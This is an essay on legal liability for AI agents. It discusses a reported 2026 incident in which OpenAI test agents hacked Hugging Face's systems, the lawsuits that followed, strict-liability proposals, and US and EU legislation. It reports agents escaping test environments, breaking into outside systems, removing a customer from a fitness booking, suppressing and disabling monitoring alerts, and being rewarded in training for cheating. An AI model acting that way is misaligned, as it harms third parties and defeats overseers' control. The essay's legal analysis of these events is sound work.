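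In other cases, a user is involved but may not deserve much blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If the man had no reason to expect hacking, his request does little to excuse the developer, though he should give the place back.

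Without an intervening act, the usual tests all favour holding OpenAI responsible. It knew what the models could do, it had seen agents defeat its controls, and it was the only party that could have stopped the run. Even without that defence, a plaintiff would still have to show that OpenAI did something wrong, or persuade a court that liability does not require fault.

### California's complaint

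Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In August, however, Iowa led 15 states in demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely (the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

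His first claim is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its testing and of letting agents into other people's systems. OpenAI allegedly gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). The accusation of deception looks fairly strong, since it doesn't depend on a new theory about who is responsible for an agent's actions. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, its admission about the monitors is strong evidence that the promise was false.

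The second claim is public nuisance. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI controls its own tests, so it can't argue lack of control, as Johnson & Johnson successfully did in the Oklahoma opioid case. It can reply that a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and that this attack mainly hurt one company. The state will need either evidence of wider harm or a judge who accepts that a serious risk to the public is enough.

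California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that agents entered government databases, including non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The count might treat a minor violation, such as leaving a note in a forbidden folder, the same as a theft from a company.

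Even so, the 80 failures raise doubts about OpenAI's explanation. In its technical report, the company attributes the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI could reply that it runs an enormous number of tests, and that 80 failures among millions would be rare. But even a low failure rate is worrying if each failure could harm strangers. The dates also matter in judging whether OpenAI was negligent in July, because it could not have learned from failures it discovered only afterwards.

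The state wants a court order, the return of money gained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI organisations the state has named. It could be much larger if the court counted each person misled by OpenAI's assurances as a separate violation. The order would probably matter more than the penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring and secure test environments. OpenAI says it has already introduced many such measures, but a court order would stop it from dropping them under commercial pressure.

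OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The complaint about unfair treatment has some force, although TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that Bonta was already examining Anthropic in September. But the complaint is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most owners didn't carry them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's position is worse than the tugboat owners', because OpenAI already had the monitor and was using it elsewhere.

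### The nonprofits' suits

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Like the state, it relied on the Unfair Competition Law, and it said it had diverted work and money to deal with the attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's claim that agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without permission, or to cause such access.

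It is difficult to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Some agents recorded that the attack was unauthorised, but it is unsettled whether a program's written reasoning can count as a company's knowledge. No employee seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. Wilful blindness is the better argument, because staff had linked the agents to misuse of the server in June and let the test continue. That shows indifference to agents getting around OpenAI's internal controls, but it is weaker evidence that anyone suspected an attack on an outside company.

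In a far more ambitious suit on 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law. They asked the court to stop all five from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on that day, and to forbid the use of AI systems to direct research into more capable AI. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) says there is substantial evidence of control problems, but he thinks the case for this order is much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown how to use them safely.

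The November suit avoids singling out OpenAI, but it would impose the same halt on a company whose agents attacked a third party as on one whose agents did not, which would reduce the incentive for better containment. By 17 November, no court had ruled on California's claims, and no ruling had been reported in either of the nonprofits' suits.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Days after OpenAI's announcement in July, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that existing law might leave Hugging Face without compensation even though everyone knew who had caused the damage.

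He begins by arguing that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised that person carefully. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*, responsibility for a wrong someone else commits on one's behalf. It requires a wrongdoer who owes legal duties, and AI agents owe none. The main federal law against hacking doesn't solve this problem, since it covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission.

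Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. Weil thinks this would be difficult because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model, and developers can't verify that a model is aligned. The developer also holds most of the evidence. California has since accused OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages.

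Lawmakers could give AI agents legal duties so that vicarious liability would apply. Weil compares the result to a nightclub's liability for its bouncer. The club must pay if he breaks a customer's arm while guarding the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were like the rough bouncer, because they used forbidden means to pursue the score that OpenAI wanted. A model that pursued its own goal would be more like the bouncer who left his post, and its developer would probably escape liability.

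This rule would be strange because a developer would be liable when a model went too far in pursuing its task, but not when the model was so misaligned that it had stopped doing the task at all. Unlike the nightclub, which only hired its employee, the developer also made the model.

Weil's own solution avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's motive. American law already imposes strict liability for some activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, the owner is liable even if the fence was good. Weil argues that training frontier models belongs in this group. OpenAI's agents hacked another company despite rules against hacking, training meant to make the models follow those rules, and an isolated environment.

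Weil also considers harms too large for any developer to pay for. A company worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to fear causing $10 trillion of damage than $100 billion, since either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge more for reckless testing, but no insurer could cover the worst cases. He therefore suggests that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of harm that nobody could have paid for.

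Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test in 100 causes an accident the developer can pay for, and one in 100,000 causes $1 trillion of damage that nobody can pay for. The unpaid damage averages $10 million per test. If courts can collect only after the smaller accidents, they would have to charge the developer an extra $1 billion for each one to make it bear the full risk.

This makes sense as an incentive but seems hard to apply in court. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would produce a tenfold error in the damages. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of awards more than nine times the victim's loss. The proposal's insurance requirement seems more practical. Weil wants it to apply before a model's release,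 because this attack came from a test and most AI rules apply only to products.

### Objections from Calo and others

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better precautions, as it has in computer security.

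Calo's prediction is probably right. Judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous have traditionally considered its value to the community, how common it is, and how much risk remains after reasonable care. But usefulness can't be decisive, because blasting is useful too and builders still pay for the windows they break. His prediction is also only about courts, and Weil accepts that legislatures may have to act. Lawmakers in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills based on a similar principle.

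A more serious problem is that Weil's category, "frontier AI development", is so broad that it covers both training a model to translate recipes and letting hundreds of agents practise hacking with their safeguards off. The hacking practice is much more like blasting, because it is deliberately dangerous and a failure of containment can hurt people outside the laboratory. Courts would more easily accept a rule limited to tests of dangerous capabilities. Such a rule might lead laboratories to test less, so it would have to be combined with a duty to test before release.

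*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict liability will stop companies from using agents at all if they have no means of managing or insuring the risk. This is a good reason to introduce insurance and liability together. But the paper is concerned more with businesses that deploy agents than with laboratories. The argument is less persuasive for a laboratory that chooses to run a hacking test, because the victims have no way to manage the risk either.

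Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, offers a middle course. She told Axios that courts can sometimes find fault without looking inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer from that fact alone that somebody was careless. In the Hugging Face case, her approach would make OpenAI explain how its agents got onto another company's servers, which would solve much of the problem of hidden evidence. Lior thinks frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but she would hold companies that host or deploy a model partly responsible if their choices contributed to the harm.

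Such an inference is fair only if careful people normally avoid this sort of accident. OpenAI has remarked that every laboratory has the problem. If agents escape even from careful laboratories, the escape alone doesn't prove negligence, but it strengthens Weil's claim that care isn't enough, which is unwelcome for OpenAI.

### Other laboratories and their testers

Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests behind Anthropic's breaches were misconfigured. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That presumably includes Google, but many of these incidents may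 only involve cheating inside a test, so they don't show that Google's agents have attacked anyone.

These cases support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, but they don't all support the same conclusion about blame. An agent that reaches the internet because somebody left a test connected by mistake reveals less about its tendencies than one that breaks through a barrier, and the human error is easier to identify. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers repeatedly, and the company had noticed some of the earlier breaches. Public accounts don't describe a similar series of warnings at Meta or Google, but both companies would need to disclose more for a fair comparison.

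Outside organizations run some of these tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ran the July tests on its own systems, so no contractor shares the blame for them.

Suppose instead that a laboratory sends a model to an outside firm for a hacking test. The firm promises a sealed environment but leaves a connection open, and the model attacks a pharmacy. The firm controlled the connection and could have checked it in an hour, so it should bear most of the blame if the laboratory had told it what the model could do. The laboratory's share grows if it knew from earlier tests that the model looked for ways out and didn't tell the firm, or if it insisted on a deadline that left no time for checks.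 Its share also grows if it could have monitored the test but nobody did.

In American law, someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, but inherently dangerous work is an exception. A builder can't avoid liability for blasting by hiring someone else to do it. The same exception seems to suit hacking tests run without safeguards. The pharmacy could then recover from the laboratory, which probably has more money than a small testing firm, and the laboratory could recover from the firm. This would also discourage laboratories from hiring the cheapest tester and staying uninvolved in how the tests are run.

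### Notice of a danger, or proof that care was not enough

OpenAI re-examined the training of the research model that led the attack. It found that as training went on, the model's agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often, and severe forms of unauthorised communication also became more common. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made further cheating more likely. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

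Evidence like this can support two accusations. If it gave OpenAI notice of a danger, the company was negligent to continue without better precautions. If it shows that models misbehave however carefully people train and contain them, negligence is the wrong legal standard, and Weil is right to compare models to tigers.

For the July attack, the rising trend is mainly evidence of negligence. OpenAI seems to have measured it only after the attack, so the trend can't prove what the company knew at the time. But OpenAI could have measured it earlier with the kind of tools it already had, and it knew in June that agents had misused the server. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and no excuse for ignoring that risk.

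Weil wrote before OpenAI published these details and treated the company's precautions as not obviously careless. That view was reasonable in July but is harder to maintain now. A monitor would probably have caught the attack, so it is a poor example of a danger that remains despite reasonable care. Hugging Face might well have won an ordinary negligence case.

Later findings support Weil's argument more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off the precaution that would have stopped the July attack, a careful laboratory may still hurt people. But once a laboratory knows its monitors may fail, the standard of care for its next test rises. It can isolate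 the machines more thoroughly, test fewer agents at once or postpone the test. The choice of liability rule decides who pays only when an agent gets past all the precautions that a sensible laboratory would take, and under negligence the victim would pay.

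## How laws and bills divide duties between developers, modifiers and users

Under negligence law, courts decide what care a developer owed only after someone has been injured. Legislatures can set duties in advance and choose who has them, which is most useful when several parties have worked on the same model. California's legislature tried this in August 2024 when it passed SB 1047, the bill that Jeremy Howard opposed. The governor vetoed it a month later, but many laws and bills since then have reused parts of it.

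### SB 1047 and other people's changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer had to write a safety plan before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer then had to test the model, and could not release it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Damage on that scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision and its actions would have been a serious crime if a person had done them. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face two years later, but caused far less damage.

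Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the bill had a marginal-risk test built into it.

The bill treated whoever first trained a model as its developer. Someone who fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new model only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A modifier below those limits had no duties under the bill, but the original developer's safety plan had to address the risk that other people would modify the model, for instance by removing its safeguards.

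Open-source developers objected that they would be held responsible for what strangers did to their models, and early drafts gave them good reason to worry. One version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted a hazardous ability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. Another, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, treated a heavily fine-tuned model as a new one but measured the fine-tuning only by computing power.

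The bill's sponsors amended it several times. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so nobody had to recall downloaded weights. It also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected modifiers against falling prices. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the minimum starts to matter once prices have fallen by two thirds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses another amendment that required developers to take only reasonable care, the usual standard in common law.

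One amendment probably introduced a drafting mistake. The final text listed the kinds of copy for which the original developer still had duties. Read literally, the only fine-tuned copies it included were those that had cost more than $10 million to modify but had stayed under the limit on computing power. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), the July version had included all copies fine-tuned with less than that amount of computing power. The literal reading left out cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove a model's refusals. A court might have read the text as if the mistake weren't there.

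Even on the reading that everyone seems to have intended, the open-source developers had grounds to complain. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the most worrying changes. The limits still make some sense, because cheap fine-tuning mostly uncovers abilities that the original developer gave the model and can best test for, while spending $10 million can add abilities that the model never had. This reasoning is weaker in biology, where a modest amount of data on pathogens may be enough to restore a dangerous ability that the developer deliberately left out.

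The bill would also have made a developer liable only if California's attorney general showed that it had broken one of its own duties, not merely because a stranger had changed its model. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A first violation that caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later ones up to 30 per cent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

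A developer could not have escaped these duties by contract, because the bill would have voided any clause that shifted the liability to a customer in exchange for access to the model. The AI provider whose terms make its business customers "solely responsible" could not have relied on those terms against the state.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by cost. He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing trivial work and none to a small, specialised model that might be equally or more dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

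The drug-design case supports Newsom's objection about small models, since MegaSyn ran on a 2015 Mac and would have been far below the bill's threshold. His argument that the law should consider whether a system is used in a high-risk setting is weaker, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know the setting, and neither can a laboratory testing an unreleased model. His veto message did not mention open-source developers, so it did not settle whether their complaint was right. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the Senate office of Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill.

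On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state find a better approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, to which he had earlier objected, along with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents to the state. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

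SB 53 dropped most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. It does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of how much the model cost. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them.

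Under SB 53, a large laboratory must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law gives an injured person no right to compensation, and it places no duties on someone who cheaply modifies another company's model. Its main effect on responsibility may be indirect. A laboratory that breaks its framework gives a plaintiff good evidence of carelessness, which is one reason for a laboratory to keep its promises vague.

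Other states followed, and audit provisions returned. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois then passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California has since enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes both as landmarks.

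### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The attack on Hugging Face drew attention to a gap in criminal law that none of these state laws was meant to fill. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to current law for a charge.

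Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, was more willing to use it. He argued that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known that they might. After the second, third or fourth case, a company "can't say that anymore". This is a good argument about what companies know of their agents in general, but the legal question is whether a company knew about a particular break-in. A company can know that its agents might hack somebody without knowing when they are doing so.

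In October 2026 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make the general kind of knowledge enough. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports separate tests for the two main parties:

| Party | When the bill would make it liable |
|---|---|
| Operator of an AI agent | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
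| Developer of an AI agent | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Developers could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said that heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

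According to MeriTalk, the operator test requires the agent to act recklessly, which is odd because recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and ignored it. Hawley had described the plan differently a few days earlier, in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which is fairer to an honest customer. The Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class knowingly ran an agent, and the agent allegedly behaved badly, but he was not reckless if he had no reason to expect hacking.

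For developers, the announced test is stricter than the one Hawley had described. He had spoken of charging companies that "know" what their agents can do, but the bill also covers companies that had reason to know. American tort law distinguishes "reason to know" from "should have known". A person has reason to know something if the information they already have would lead a sensible person to infer it. A person who "should have known" may also have had a duty to find out. If courts applied this distinction, the bill would not by itself require a developer to test, and a laboratory might think it legally safer not to.

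That escape is hard to use for hacking, because so much information is public. The British and American institutes published what Kimi K3 could do to a simulated company network. A developer whose new model writes better code than K3 would struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect a similar ability, even if it had run no tests. The phrase would better protect developers who don't know what their models can do in a field where fewer people publish results.

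At the Senate hearing, Hawley said that anyone who makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm. That sounds like strict liability for developers, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as pushing for it. The bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. It is close to ordinary negligence in civil cases but severe in criminal ones, since people rarely go to prison for failing to take reasonable precautions unless somebody has died or the carelessness was gross. Speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*).

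Existing law already applies to many operators. Dickinson Wright cites a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. The bill would therefore change less for companies that use agents carelessly than for those that develop them.

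### An open-weight developer under the bill

The bill's developer test would be hard to apply to a company like Moonshot because the test concerns people who develop agents. The panel that Keith covered defined an agent as a system that uses a model to make decisions and surrounding software to act on other systems. A company that publishes only weights could argue that whoever wrote the surrounding software developed the agent. If a court accepted this, the duty would fall on a small firm or a volunteer, and the party that knew most about the model's hacking ability would have no duty. The argument would be much weaker if the company had trained the model to use tools and advertised it for agents.

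If the publisher of the weights counts as a developer, it must have reasonable safeguards against the model's use for hacking, but it is well known that users can remove the model's refusals. A court could hold that refusals are still a reasonable precaution because they stop people who don't bother to remove them, in which case almost any open release would pass. Or it could hold that a safeguard is not reasonable if the developer expects strangers to delete it, in which case nobody could safely publish a model that is good at hacking. Since hacking ability tends to come with programming ability, that might rule out most of the best open-weight models.

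Congress could avoid both extremes by saying what it expects of developers before a release. It might ask them to test the model with its refusals removed and compare it with what is already available. It could then forbid release only if the added danger is serious. Otherwise, the bill leaves the most important decision about open weights to the first judge who hears a case.

Developers of security tools have a related problem. Someone who publishes a hacking agent for professional testers knows that it can hack, because that is its purpose. The agent has to be able to break into systems, so reasonable safeguards might instead limit it to networks that its user has named, a restriction that honest testers would accept but criminals would remove.

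### The getaway car

Critics of the bill think it blames the wrong people. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a column written while the bill was still being worked on, compared it to making carmakers pay when robbers escape in one of their cars. The columnist gave the example of Chinese hackers who impersonated Trump administration officials, and blamed only the hackers for their crimes.

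This repeats Howard's argument about general-purpose tools. It works for the columnist's example but not for the attack that prompted the bill, because nobody was controlling OpenAI's agents when they entered Hugging Face's servers. A closer comparison would be a self-driving car that robbed a bank because its owner had asked it to fetch some cash, and few people would excuse the manufacturer from explaining that.

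Still, the comparison shows a weakness in the developer test. Just as every carmaker has reason to know that robbers like fast cars, every developer of a good programming agent will soon have reason to know that it can hack. If almost all developers meet the knowledge condition, the test depends only on whether their safeguards were reasonable. A better knowledge condition would be that the developer had reason to know its agent made hacking much easier than it already was.

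The columnist also feared that heavy penalties would slow American companies down while China caught up. Several senators at the hearing shared this concern, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The concern supports keeping safeguards cheap and exemptions clear, but it is a weaker argument for having no rule, because other American businesses also bear losses when an agent escapes.

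### Suing over an AI system as a product

A year earlier, Hawley had introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Senate with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. Their *AI LEAD Act*, which is not limited to hacking, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It has separate provisions for developers and for deployers, meaning those who put a system to use.

A claimant could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product or warning about its dangers. A claimant could also win without proving carelessness, by showing that the developer broke an express warranty or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The text reproduced by congress.wiki also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as a developer. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no threshold of cost or computing power, so a firm that spent a few thousand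 dollars removing a model's refusals could count as a developer if a court thought the change substantial. That seems right for a firm that sells the result. It would be harsher on a student who posts an experiment, because taking care would not defeat a claim that the product was unreasonably dangerous.

The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, so that victims have someone on whom to serve a claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* guide to the bill explains that a deployer may stand in for a developer and be liable to the same extent. An American company that built a product on Kimi could therefore have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes, which would encourage it to check the model first but might also deter it from using open-weight models. Like SB 1047, the bill would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability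 unenforceable.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The danger is greatest for small developers, who would face lawsuits in every state over uses they never imagined. Some claims under the bill need no proof of carelessness, so even a careful small firm could lose. The bill would change less for the largest laboratories, since Florida is already suing OpenAI for both negligence and strict product liability.

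The Rhode Island and New York bills, which follow reasoning like Weil's, go further when nobody else is at fault. They would make a developer pay, without proof of carelessness or a defect, if its model injures a bystander in a way that would be a legal wrong had a human done it. The rule doesn't apply if a user or modifier meant the harm or should have expected it, because the victim can sue that person. In the waterworks story, Aldine would not be liable under this rule, because Drew intended the attack and Bexley had carelessly removed the refusals. Aldine would be liable if Bexley and its customer had both been careful, and the agent had broken into the waterworks by itself after the customer asked for a routine repair.

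This division is neat because it makes the developer an insurer only for harm for which no one else would be liable. But a developer could defend itself by finding someone else to blame. Victims might spend years in court over whether a user should have expected the harm, and if the court found that the user should have, they could be left with a claim against someone who has no money.

Illinois has considered a bill, SB 3444, that would instead shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for very large harms if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would keep the threat of lawsuits from discouraging disclosure, but it would protect far more than the reports. A laboratory could accurately describe its weak safeguards, fail to improve them through ordinary carelessness, and owe nothing to the victims of a catastrophe. A narrower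 rule would bar plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence without changing the developer's duty of care.

### Congress and state law

As of 9 November 2026, the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents (Dickinson Wright), and the proposals in Congress took different approaches. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create national rules and temporarily override some state law (Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*). The same article describes another bill, which would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and to models that took at least $100 million of computing power. Violations could cost these companies up to $20 million a day.

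*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) provides for licensed outside bodies to assess the largest developers. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. In October, Trahan proposed a separate CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

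Whether Congress creates a duty of care is closely connected to whether it overrides state law, because negligence and product liability in the United States are mostly state law. If Congress overrode only the states' safety statutes, an injured person could still sue under those liability laws. If it overrode the liability laws too and put no federal duty in their place, a developer might owe its victims less than an appliance manufacturer does. OpenAI pressed Congress in September to pass what it called foundational safety legislation. A company can reasonably want one national rule instead of fifty, but in return that rule ought to include a duty to the people the company could hurt.

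President Trump has rejected most new regulation and has issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one. Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, both Democratic senators, introduced a bill to reverse the order. Murphy's office quotes Schatz as saying that states "must not be penalized" for protecting the public while Congress decides. The White House prefers voluntary commitments that it describes as "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pointed out at the September hearing that a company could simply stop considering itself bound by them.

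None of the federal bills looked close to passing. The RedState columnist thought it was too late in that Congress for a liability bill and told readers to watch the next one.

### The European rules on models

The European Union has separate laws for developers' duties and for compensation. The AI Act sets out what developers must do before and after they release a model, and regulators enforce it with fines. The new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product.

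Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The reasoning is that people can examine a published model themselves. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, because people cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

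The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, pose such risk. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Europe has thus rejected the view that openness is itself a safeguard, at least for the largest models. It has not banned releasing the weights, but the duty to reduce risks can achieve little for copies that the provider no longer controls.

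A modifier can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would need more than 10^25. Few firms use close to that much computing power. A modifier who becomes a provider generally has to document only the modification.

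The European threshold of one third and the 30 per cent built into SB 1047's limits are nearly the same. Both measure how much computing power a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. Removing a model's refusals takes so little that the person who does it never reaches either threshold. A lawmaker could instead give duties to anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model above a certain capability and publishes the result. That rule would be hard to enforce against thousands of hobbyists, many of them anonymous, but a site like Hugging Face could apply it to the few altered models that matter most.

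From 2 December 2026 the AI Act will also ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The Act's bans cover free and open-source systems too. As in American law after *Cox*, it is easier to act against an app or add-on made to undress people in images than against the general image model behind it.

### The European rules on compensation

The Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will not have to debate whether chatbots are products, as American courts are doing. Liability is strict, but an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

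The Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, they can presume that its product was defective. Hugging Face could not have used this rule to get evidence from OpenAI, because only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for harms such as death, injury and damage to property or data that they don't use for work.

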